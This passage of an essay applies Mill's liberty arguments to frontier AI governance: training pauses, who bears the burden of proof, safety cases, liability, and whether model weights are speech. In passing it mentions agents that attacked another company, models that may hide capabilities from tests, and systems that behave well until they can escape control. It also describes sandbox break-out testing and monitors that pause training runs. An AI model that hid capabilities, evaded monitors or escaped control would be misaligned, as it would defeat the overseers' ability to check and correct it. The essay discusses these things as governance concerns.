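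Pauses do have drawbacks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the attack and early evidence about Astra's abilities. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, restarted the main one on 28 August, and paused again in September.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei called this a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, raising more than $81 billion. Its shares rose 8% after it announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would cost them much. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,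 2026) describes a statement criticizing the risks Anthropic was taking, now signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates.

The two companies' pauses are therefore different kinds of evidence. OpenAI stopped because its agents had attacked another company, and anyone can weigh that fact without trusting OpenAI's motives. Anthropic's delay suggests that it thinks better safeguards are worth waiting at least six weeks for, which is compatible with many beliefs about catastrophe. Each company decides when its own safeguards are good enough to continue. OpenAI has already made that decision once, and Anthropic says it may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

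## Whether the state must prove danger or the developer safety

If a government, rather than AI companies, decided whether training could resume, it would need a rule for cases the evidence doesn't settle. If two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold a carter's wagon, the wagon crosses when officials have to prove danger and stays put when the carter has to prove safety. The evidence that frontier AI could cause mass death is so incomplete that whichever side bears the burden of proof will probably lose.

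### The presumption of liberty

Mill put the burden of proof on the state in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), his attack on the laws that kept wives under their husbands' control. He points out that in a murder trial the accuser has to prove guilt, and the accused doesn't have to prove innocence. He says the same of practical matters, where the burden is "supposed to be with those who are against liberty". Feinberg's presumption of liberty starts from the same rule.

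One argument for making the state prove danger is that a restraint causes a certain loss, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. Another is that hardly anyone can prove a general negative. A knife maker couldn't show that no customer will ever stab anybody, and a general-purpose AI model has far more uses to check than a knife.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer recommends letting people try new technologies unless critics make a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm. He argues that people discover most of a technology's faults by using it, and can then correct them. The internet has helped many fraudsters, so its inventors would have failed if they had needed to prove that it wouldn't.

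Dean Ball's proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* keeps the presumption that nobody needs permission to train a model, but gives developers a reason to volunteer evidence. A developer could ask one of several competing private bodies, authorized by the government, to certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from tort liability (liability for wrongfully injuring someone) when customers misuse its models. Ball would regulate whole companies rather than single models, partly because developers now change a model's weights almost every week.

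Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers who compete by being lenient. A bigger weakness is that companies expecting to fail certification can opt out and face only ordinary liability, though they may be the ones that most need inspecting.

Mill's presumption against restraint is weaker than it looks. His remark that "all restraint, *quâ* restraint, is an evil" comes from his discussion of trade, where he immediately adds that restraints on trade affect only conduct "which society is competent to restrain" and are wrong only because they don't produce the desired results. He therefore treats restraint as bad in itself and expects whoever wants it to make the case, but he doesn't say how much proof is enough. He lets society act on a "probability of damage", so he can hardly have wanted officials to prove a future harm beyond reasonable doubt, even though the comparison with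 a murder trial suggests a very high standard.

### The case for making developers prove safety

People who want developers to prove safety often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in a weaker and a stronger form. Under the weaker form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes one objection to restraint without requiring anybody to prove safety. The stronger form, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists set out in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

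In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law. They conclude that the human right to life obliges states to act against the risk of human extinction from AI. They don't claim that the risk is high, and say that most of the experts who warn about it don't either. If they are right, a government must justify doing nothing as much as it must justify interfering. However, a state might fulfil this duty by requiring tests, so the duty doesn't by itself put the burden of proof on developers.

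Companies in other industries already have to provide evidence of safety in advance. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it has given the regulator evidence that the drug is safe and effective. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets safety standards before the plane carries passengers, and the operator of a nuclear plant needs a licence. Few people see these rules as a serious violation of liberty. But legislators have often needed a disaster to persuade them. American law began to require evidence of a drug's safety in 1938, the year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Legislators couldn't correct the law in this way after an AI disaster that left no survivors.

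Nuclear power is also a warning that such a burden can cause harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas plants, but he thinks American regulation has almost entirely stifled them. If he is right, some people have died from coal smoke because the safer technology faced stricter rules.

The boldest application of the argument to AI is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

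A conditional prohibition like this would stop careful and careless companies alike until scientists agreed about the whole class of systems, whereas licensing would let a careful company go ahead by making the case for its own system. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban is harder to defend on Mill's terms, because it would remain in force even if someone showed that a system threatened nobody.

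### Two kinds of error

A government can make two mistakes here. It can stop work that was safe, or it can permit work that turns out to be fatal. Let *S* be the cost of wrongly stopping, *L* the loss from wrongly permitting, and *p* the probability that the work is fatal. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, which means when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*).

The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. With AI, wrongly permitting a project is the worse error. If wrongly stopping it caused 600,000 deaths (the invented figure for a year's delay to new medicines) and wrongly permitting it caused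 8 billion, stopping would be the better choice whenever *p* was above about one in 13,000, provided it removed the whole danger.

The formula doesn't specify who must supply the evidence, but a threshold that low puts most of the burden on the developer. Officials can easily argue that the risk might be as high as one in 13,000, while a developer would need extraordinary evidence to rule that out. This standard is too broad, because even the mathematician would have to prove his paper safe. The low threshold should therefore apply only to risks with a specified mechanism and some evidence for it.

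Irreversibility strengthens the case for putting the burden on the developer, because a government can later allow a project it wrongly stopped but can't undo an extinction. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives irreversibility a similar role by including "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for preparing in advance for a dangerous capability.

Defenders of liberty can reply that stopping is less reversible than it looks. Lifting a ban on a treatment can't help the patients who died waiting for it. A banned technology also can't build the record of safe use that might justify lifting the ban. The public blames regulators for the deaths they allow and hardly ever for the cures they delay, so officials have little reason to correct needless delays. These are good reasons to give any restraint an expiry date and to use the time to learn about the technology,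 but they don't make wrongly restraining it as serious an error as wrongly allowing it.

The developer has the model, the test results and the logs, while officials mostly have what it chooses to tell them. If the state had to prove danger without access to these, it would often fail even when the danger was real. Worse, the developer would have an incentive not to look for dangers, since any test might produce evidence against it. Requiring the developer to show safety reverses this incentive, because it could not deploy a model without testing it. But the developer could still hide unfavourable results, so someone independent has to check its evidence.

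### How a safety case works

Many dangerous industries handle this burden of proof with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a regulator or a company's board bases its decision on it. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. Safety cases became popular after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that companies could follow every design rule without thinking about what might go wrong.

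Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The first three rows below summarize their sketch, and the last lists doubts a reviewer might raise.

| Part | Outline |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in 10 million a year |
| Argument | The model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries. Experts have listed the capabilities it would need, and it has none of them |
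| Evidence | Tests for each capability, reports from outsiders who tried to find dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model |
| Remaining doubt | The model may have hidden a capability, the experts may have overlooked a route to disaster, or users may improve the model more than the forecast allows |

The sketch addresses part of the last doubt by limiting how long the case remains valid. The case allows for a year of expected improvements and some additional training, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds this allowance.

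Testing alone can't establish a claim as demanding as this one. If a system goes through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support a limit of 0.3% per test. To show from experience that the risk of disaster is below one in 10 million a year, we would need about 30 million years of operation without one. Most of our confidence therefore has to come from the safety argument, where doubts about each claim accumulate. If the argument depends on eight independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all eight are true is only 92%. If any of them is false, the argument no longer shows that a catastrophe won't happen, although it doesn't follow that one will.

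The argument in the table is already out of date for hacking. OpenAI can't say that GPT-6 Astra is too weak to do serious damage when it has given the model its highest rating for that ability. It has to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its skills to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

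Critics also say that safety cases create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

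In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models complex in new ways. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines include keeping tamper-proof records of what models do and pausing a run automatically when monitors raise a serious alarm. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training.

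These guidelines put the burden on the team that wants to continue. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is a real change from letting a run continue until somebody proves it is dangerous. But the managers with a veto all work for the company that wants the model, so the public still depends on the company's judgement.

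### Proving that an untrained system is safe

Safety cases are usually about finished products. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context", but before training there is no model to test.

Some scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher (not the Saunders who writes about Mill), notes that before the first test, in 1945, they did calculations that seemed to rule this out beyond reasonable doubt. They could do so because they understood the relevant physics, whereas no theory of comparable quality predicts what an AI training run will produce.

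A developer can partly avoid this problem by arguing that its training environment is secure. A model that can't reach the internet or otherwise communicate with the outside world can do much less harm during training, whatever it learns. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest existing models try to break out of the training environment. These tests are useful evidence, but a new model may be better at escaping than the models used in them. They also provide little evidence about the risks after training, when the model has to leave that environment to be of much use to customers.

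A developer might instead have to show only that the next stage of training is safe enough. Aviation authorities do something similar. Nobody can certify a new aircraft before it has flown, so they let manufacturers make test flights under restrictions, such as keeping away from towns. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it put its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and collect evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The method works if danger grows gradually enough for each stage to give fair warning of the next, but not if a dangerous capability appears suddenly, as some capabilities have.

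A developer might be able to justify one limited stage of training inside a well-tested container. It almost certainly couldn't show before training that a whole system would meet a risk limit of one in 10 million. It also couldn't produce a scientific consensus about superintelligence, since Hinton and LeCun disagree about how worrying the risk is.

The October 2025 statement would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. If they can't agree until they have studied a superintelligent system, the prohibition prevents anyone from meeting its condition. Supporters can answer that scientists might learn enough from weaker systems, and that if the only way to find out whether something will kill everyone is to build it, we shouldn't build it. This seems a fair answer, but anyone who gives it should defend the measure as a ban that may never end.

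### Liability and insurance

Liability seems to offer a middle course, because neither the state nor the developer has to prove anything beforehand. The developer can proceed but must pay for any harm it causes. According to Lawfare, tort law already applies to frontier developers by default.

Weil thinks that courts consider too little under ordinary negligence law. If he hits a pedestrian with his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that takes the standard precautions will probably escape liability even if it knows that they are inadequate. He therefore wants strict liability, which already makes people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Strict liability makes use of the developer's better knowledge of its model, since a company that privately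 thinks its model is dangerous will expect a large bill. If the law also makes the company buy insurance, the insurer has money at stake and can insist on tests.

The arrangement fails when the loss is more than the company and its insurer can pay. Suppose they have $100 billion between them and courts award $10 million for each death. They can pay for 10,000 deaths, and if the model kills another million people, the additional deaths cost them nothing. Extinction would leave nobody to sue. Apocalypse insurance would cover even that, because it is paid in advance, but only if people could agree on a price.

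Weil's solution is for courts to add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk when a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Whether this works depends on how many such near misses there are. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the insurable maximum, but with ten they can cover only ten times as much. In the example, those limits are 10 million and 100,000 deaths. Covering the extinction of 8 billion people would take 800,000 near misses.

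The American economist Robin Hanson suggested a formula for such damages in *Foom Liability* (2023), whose title uses a slang word for an AI system's sudden self-improvement. The developer would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>,

where *H* is the harm, *M* and *F* are numbers that the law would set, and *N* counts how many of eight warning signs, such as deception or stealing, contributed to the harm. If *M* and *H* are both $1 million, *F* is 5 and there are four warning signs, the developer owes $1.25 billion. A judge could apply this more easily than a general instruction to charge for the risk of catastrophe. But somebody would still have to choose *M* and *F*, and a sensible choice depends on how often such incidents lead to something much worse.

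A court would find it hard to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage, was a near miss for a catastrophe or just a serious break-in. Weil also recognizes that a system that would escape human control if it could might behave well until it was able to succeed, leaving few near misses for which to hold its developer liable. Liability also does little to deter governments, which the law generally protects from lawsuits. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, we may need a system of approval like the one for drugs. Liability therefore leaves open whether the state must prove danger or the developer safety when the risk is of the worst disasters.

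### Proposals that divide the burden

The proposals differ most clearly in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Proposal | What happens if nobody can prove danger or safety |
|---|---|
| Ball's private certification | The developer goes ahead without a certificate and faces ordinary liability |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The developer goes ahead |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | The developer goes ahead below a capability limit, but the government may stop it above the limit |
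| The October 2025 statement | Nobody may develop superintelligence |
| The Sanders and Casar bill | Nobody may ever develop it |

Anthropic's draft bill leaves the burden of proof on the state. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Requiring the risk to be "imminent" has the same drawback as Rothbard's requirement of immediacy, because the proof may come too late.

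A month later Anthropic's chief executive proposed something stricter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause and says that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero". But his outline would let the government block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Weak safeguards above those limits would be reason enough to act. Unlike Ball, he would keep developers liable in tort even if they followed the rules. On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a similar proposal, which would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold.

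Dividing the burden of proof between the state and the developer fits Mill better than giving all of it to either side. The state would first have to show that a class of systems threatens other people, specifying the mechanism and giving some evidence that it operates. This respects the presumption of liberty and spares the mathematician and nearly all software developers from having to prove their work safe. Anyone who wants to build a system of that class would then have to show that it is safe enough, because the developer has the evidence and a fatal mistake can't be corrected. The state can already meet its part of the burden for models that hack as well as Astra, but not yet for the claim that a system will escape control and kill millions.

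People who fear loss of control will object that the state may get this evidence too late. That is a serious objection, and part of the answer is to require less proof for lighter measures. A developer loses much less by having to run tests and show outsiders the results than by having to stop, so the state could require testing and disclosure on weaker evidence. It would then be more likely to find out about a dangerous system in time to stop it.

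## Whether publishing research or model weights is speech or action

A developer who has to show that a system is safe may reply that publishing it is speech. Mill protects discussion much more strongly than other conduct. In the first chapter of *On Liberty* he demands "absolute freedom of opinion and sentiment on all subjects", including scientific ones, and he treats the freedom to publish opinions as practically inseparable from the freedom to hold them. If a research paper or a file of weights counts as discussion, its danger may be no reason to restrain it.

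### The corn dealer and the tyrant

Mill illustrates the limits of this freedom at the start of the third chapter of *On Liberty*. A newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says so to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, or who passes around a placard saying it there. In that setting the words are "a positive instigation to some mischievous act".

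The opinion is the same in the newspaper and on the doorstep, so its content can't explain why Mill treats the two cases differently. Nor can the amount of harm it might do. Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, points out that the newspaper's writers may hope for political changes that would be disastrous for corn dealers, and Mill would still let them publish. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill’s On Liberty Obsolete?*, adds that the press reaches a far larger audience than a speaker on a doorstep, yet Mill never counts this against the press.

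In a footnote to the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses tyrannicide, the killing of a tyrant by a private citizen. The British government had recently prosecuted publishers of pamphlets that defended it. Mill thinks people must be free to argue that tyrannicide is right, however immoral the doctrine may seem. He thinks the law may punish someone for urging a specific killing, but "only if an overt act has followed" and the urging can be shown to have at least a probable connection to it.

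The corn-dealer passage contains no such condition, and seems to let the law punish the speaker even if the mob goes home quietly. Mill doesn't reconcile the two passages. The time available may explain the difference. Someone who reads a pamphlet can think it over and hear the other side, so the law can wait to see whether anybody acts, whereas a mob at the door may act before anyone can reply.

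### Does Mill think speech is harmless?

How far Mill's protection of speech covers a developer depends on why Mill grants it. The simplest explanation is that he thinks speech is harmless. Jacobson notes that several sympathetic readers define "harm" narrowly to make this believable, but he doubts that this can work, since words can wound people and lead others to injure them. This explanation wouldn't help the developer anyway, because if speech is free only because it is harmless, a dangerous publication has no claim to protection.

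The other explanations accept that speech can do harm. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer classed speech as other-regarding conduct that Mill nonetheless exempts from state control for separate reasons. Jacobson puts it inside the sphere of liberty, next to thought, because people do much of their thinking by talking to each other. On his reading, an opinion's harmfulness is no reason at all to suppress it. Mill protects every opinion, identified by its content, but not every act of stating one, because the same words can amount to incitement, conspiracy or fraud in some settings.

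Blasi offers a utilitarian explanation. Mill says hardly anything about the damage that discussion can do, and Blasi infers that he was comparing whole categories. On this reading, discussion of general questions does so much good overall that the harm from particular opinions can't outweigh it. This category is narrower than "speech" because it covers only contributions to a debate about what is true or desirable. A message with a purely practical function gets only the ordinary protection of the harm principle, applied case by case.

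Blasi's reading seems the most useful one for AI because it explains why Mill protects the newspaper despite the danger but not the man on the doorstep. On this reading, danger alone doesn't remove the protection, but the developer must first show that the publication contributes to a discussion.

### Mill's reasons and four kinds of publication

Mill gives four reasons for free discussion at the end of his second chapter. The opinion we silence may be true, since we aren't infallible. Even if it is mostly false, it may contain part of the truth, which comes out only when opinions collide. The other two reasons concern opinions that are wholly true. Unless people have to defend such an opinion, they hold it as a prejudice, and its meaning gradually fades until it no longer affects how they live. The table combines the last two reasons as "living belief".

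| Publication | Fallibility | Testing of truth | Living belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument about AI policy | Applies fully | Applies fully | Applies fully |
| A research paper | Applies fully | Applies fully | Applies to its conclusions |
| A detailed method for causing harm | Applies weakly | Applies among specialists | Hardly applies |
| A file of weights | Applies only indirectly | Applies indirectly, because people test claims with it | Hardly applies |

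Mill's principle clearly protects policy arguments. A writer may argue that governments should abolish every restriction on AI, that it would be good if machines replaced humanity, or that AI companies are so dangerous that sabotaging their data centres is justified. He would lose that protection, like Mill's speaker outside the corn dealer's house, if he made the last argument to an angry crowd at the gates of a data centre.

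Research papers make claims that can be false and that other researchers can check, so Mill's reasons apply to them almost fully. One of those reasons is that we are justified in acting on an opinion only if others have been completely free to contradict it. A government that permits a training run because it accepts a developer's safety case is acting on an opinion. If outsiders are forbidden to publish evidence that the safety case is wrong, the government has much less reason to trust it.

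Some papers make dangerous work easier, for example by describing a cheaper way to train a model. But publishing the paper does not train a model. Readers still have to obtain the chips, write the software and decide what to build, and a government can regulate any of those steps without restricting the paper.

A detailed method for causing harm is a harder case. Suppose a biologist discovers how to make a virus spread more easily and writes down every step. The finding that this is possible matters to everybody, because it affects how laboratories should work and how much vaccine to store. The exact steps matter mainly to people who want to carry them out or check them.

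Mill's argument from fallibility works best against a censor who thinks an opinion is false. An official who withholds the steps of a method usually does so because he thinks they are correct, since a method that doesn't work is much less dangerous. Mill also argues that when people want to suppress an opinion as harmful rather than false, its harmfulness is itself a matter of opinion and needs just as much discussion. That argument applies here too, because the official may be wrong about the danger. But people can mostly discuss whether a method is dangerous without printing it in full, and the few specialists who need the details can get them privately.

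Grammar can't settle whether the method is an opinion. "Heat the mixture for an hour" is an instruction and can't be true or false, but "if you heat the mixture for an hour, it will become poisonous" is a factual claim. On Jacobson's reading, Mill protects any factual opinion, so he might have to protect the second sentence and not the first, though a poisoner could use either. It is more sensible to ask, as Blasi does, what the publication is for. A textbook that explains how viruses spread is part of a discussion even if a terrorist learns something from it, while a complete weapon protocol containing only what the user needs is mostly not part of one.

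Model weights are even less like an opinion. A file of billions of numbers contains no claim about the world that a reader could contradict, and looking at it does not make anyone hold a belief more vividly. It has its effects when somebody runs it, perhaps to write a poem or to break into a hospital's network.

### Weights as instruments of inquiry

Supporters of open weights can answer that people use these files to think and argue, even though they can't read them. A letter Microsoft (2026) published in August notes that people can inspect and modify these models as well as run them. A researcher with the weights can look for a hidden capability, repeat an experiment after the developer has changed its product, or check a claim the developer doesn't want checked. Other people use models to write essays and political satire.

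This is a good argument, and it shows that Mill's reasons for protecting opinion apply to weights indirectly, as they do to a telescope. A telescope expresses no opinion, but a government that banned telescopes to stop people from arguing about the planets would be suppressing the debate. Mill makes a similar point when he says that the state might as well forbid a man to drink wine as purposely make it impossible for him to get any. So banning a model because its output criticizes the government, or because people use it to do so, restrains opinion, even though the law refers only to a file.

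But usefulness for inquiry doesn't exempt an instrument from every rule. Physicists learn things from nuclear reactors that they couldn't learn from books, and few people would call a reactor licence censorship. The rule's purpose matters, and so does what people can still find out under it. If a government stops a developer from publishing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, it could require the developer to let independent researchers study the model on the developer's machines. Researchers would be worse off than if they had the weights, because they would depend on the developer's cooperation and might not be able to modify the model freely. That loss counts against the restraint at the second stage of the two-stage test. If the model has no dangerous capabilities, there is no danger to weigh against the loss, and the restraint fails.

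### How American courts have treated code

American law on free speech differs from Mill's position. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits only governments, whereas Mill also worried about pressure from neighbours and employers. The amendment can also protect music, which contains no claim that anyone could refute. A court might therefore protect a file that Mill's reasons don't apply to, or allow a restriction that he would have opposed.

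The main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish the program or the paper describing it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people can read, was speech. It reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in code much as mathematicians do in equations. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. As a result, the most famous ruling that code is speech has no legal force, as Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

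Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The case involved a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It left open whether the export rules were valid anyway. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs could be speech between programmers. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

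The most relevant ruling of 2026 concerns a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing a firearm to residents who aren't licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, argued that all computer code is speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) rejected this argument for a federal appeals court, holding that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent". She considered a musical score a bad comparison because a score has no purely functional use. Judges have to look at what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code and what it conveys.

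The company lost because it hadn't told the court enough about its files, so the ruling doesn't establish that gun files aren't speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even argues that the decision improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code. Defense Distributed (2026) asks the Supreme Court in its petition whether code that communicates something is automatically covered by the First Amendment or needs further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) listed no decision a week later.

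Rozenshtein argues that weights fall on the functional side. An engineer can read source code and see what it does, but even an expert can't do this with weights, which serve mainly as instructions for a machine to process an input. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand somebody one, but if that made padlocks speech, everything would be speech, because everything conveys information about itself.

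He allows some exceptions. A ban on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who need the model in order to speak, although most users use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important aim unrelated to suppressing the protest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

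Others read the precedents more generously. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. A comment led by CDT and Mozilla, which Rozenshtein was answering, warns that export controls on weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue.

Under Krause's test, the answer may depend on the release. A university that publishes a small model alongside a paper, so that other researchers can examine it, has a better claim than a company that publishes a hacking model as a product. Even if weights are covered, *Corley* suggests that a narrow law aimed at what they do might survive.

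### Whether a model's answers are speech

A court could treat a model's answers as speech without treating its weights as speech, just as a film is speech and a projector isn't. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to Courthouse News.

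She was deciding only whether the case could continue, though many people have quoted that sentence as if it settled the matter. The Free Speech Center reports that she limited her remark to "this stage" and let the company invoke its users' right to receive what the chatbots produce. The case then settled. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks that many chatbot answers are protected. Other courts will soon have to decide. For example, a widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She has asked a federal court to reject the company's free-speech defence, according to *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026).

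*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech organization FIRE, describes an older case in which two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court refused to make the publisher pay, because authors who feared such lawsuits might stop writing about anything risky. Krause cites the same case because the court contrasted the book with an aeronautical chart, which it regarded as a technical tool, more like a compass, that users simply rely on.

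A chatbot's answer about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia in some ways, and Mill's reasons cover it fairly well, since other people can point out a mistake. But a model can also act. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* compares this with David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law punished him for destroying the card and not for his message. Similarly, an AI agent that breaks into a network does so by producing text, but a law against the break-in applies to the intrusion and not to what the text says.

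### A newspaper that comes with a key

Publishing model weights looks at first like printing an opinion in a newspaper rather than delivering it to an excited mob. The developer addresses everybody, urges nobody to commit a crime, and expects most people who download the file to use it harmlessly. Mill's footnote on tyrannicide also seems to favour the developer, who has instigated nothing and could object that no overt act has followed.

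But the newspaper article is tolerable partly because so much has to happen before it can lead to a riot. Readers have to believe it and care enough to act, and meanwhile the corn dealers can publish a reply. Blasi notes that digital technology has already weakened this safeguard, because a speaker who reaches millions needs to persuade only a tiny fraction of them to cause destruction. He doubts that this would have changed Mill's mind, given how highly Mill valued free discussion.

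Releasing model weights removes more of the safeguard than publishing a widely read article does, because no one has to be persuaded for the release to do harm. Someone who already wants to attack a water company becomes more able to do it, and no reply from the company's defenders will reduce that ability. The developer also can't recall the copies, whereas an editor can print a correction to an article.

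Suppose the newspaper prints its article about corn dealers and encloses a key that opens every corn warehouse in the country. The editor says the key is part of his argument because it proves that the locks are bad. He has a point, and an expert who wanted to check his claim would need a key. But a court could stop him from enclosing the key without restricting the article. He could show the key to a few locksmiths and give the dealers a month to change their locks before he sent it to anyone else.

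Publishing dangerous model weights belongs with Mill's discussion of poisons, not instigation. He would let the law take precautions before a sale of arsenic, even though the seller urges nobody to commit murder and no overt act has followed. Publication is therefore subject to the ordinary two-stage test. The developer's responsibility for what downloaders choose to do is a separate issue, as is the fear that restricting open weights would put too much power in a few hands.

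The test may soon apply to a real case, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra at hacking during 2027. A developer who wanted to publish such a model could fairly ask for time-limited restrictions, because the model becomes less dangerous once people have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. This argument is weaker for biology, because people can't quickly fix weaknesses in the human immune system.

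Cheaper training would make research papers harder to classify as speech or action. A paper that explains how to build a dangerous model does little direct harm while only a handful of companies can afford to follow it, and it gives their critics something to examine. If a hobbyist could follow it over a weekend, it would be much closer to the biologist's protocol. Mill's reasons would still protect the paper's conclusions, but they would protect the exact settings much less.

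## Whether other people's free choices relieve the developer

Even if publishing weights isn't speech, a developer can object that somebody else does the harm. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The developer didn't want anyone to die. It made a useful tool, and a competent adult chose to attack a hospital with it. Perhaps society should restrain the criminal and leave the developer alone.

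### Causing harm and preventing it

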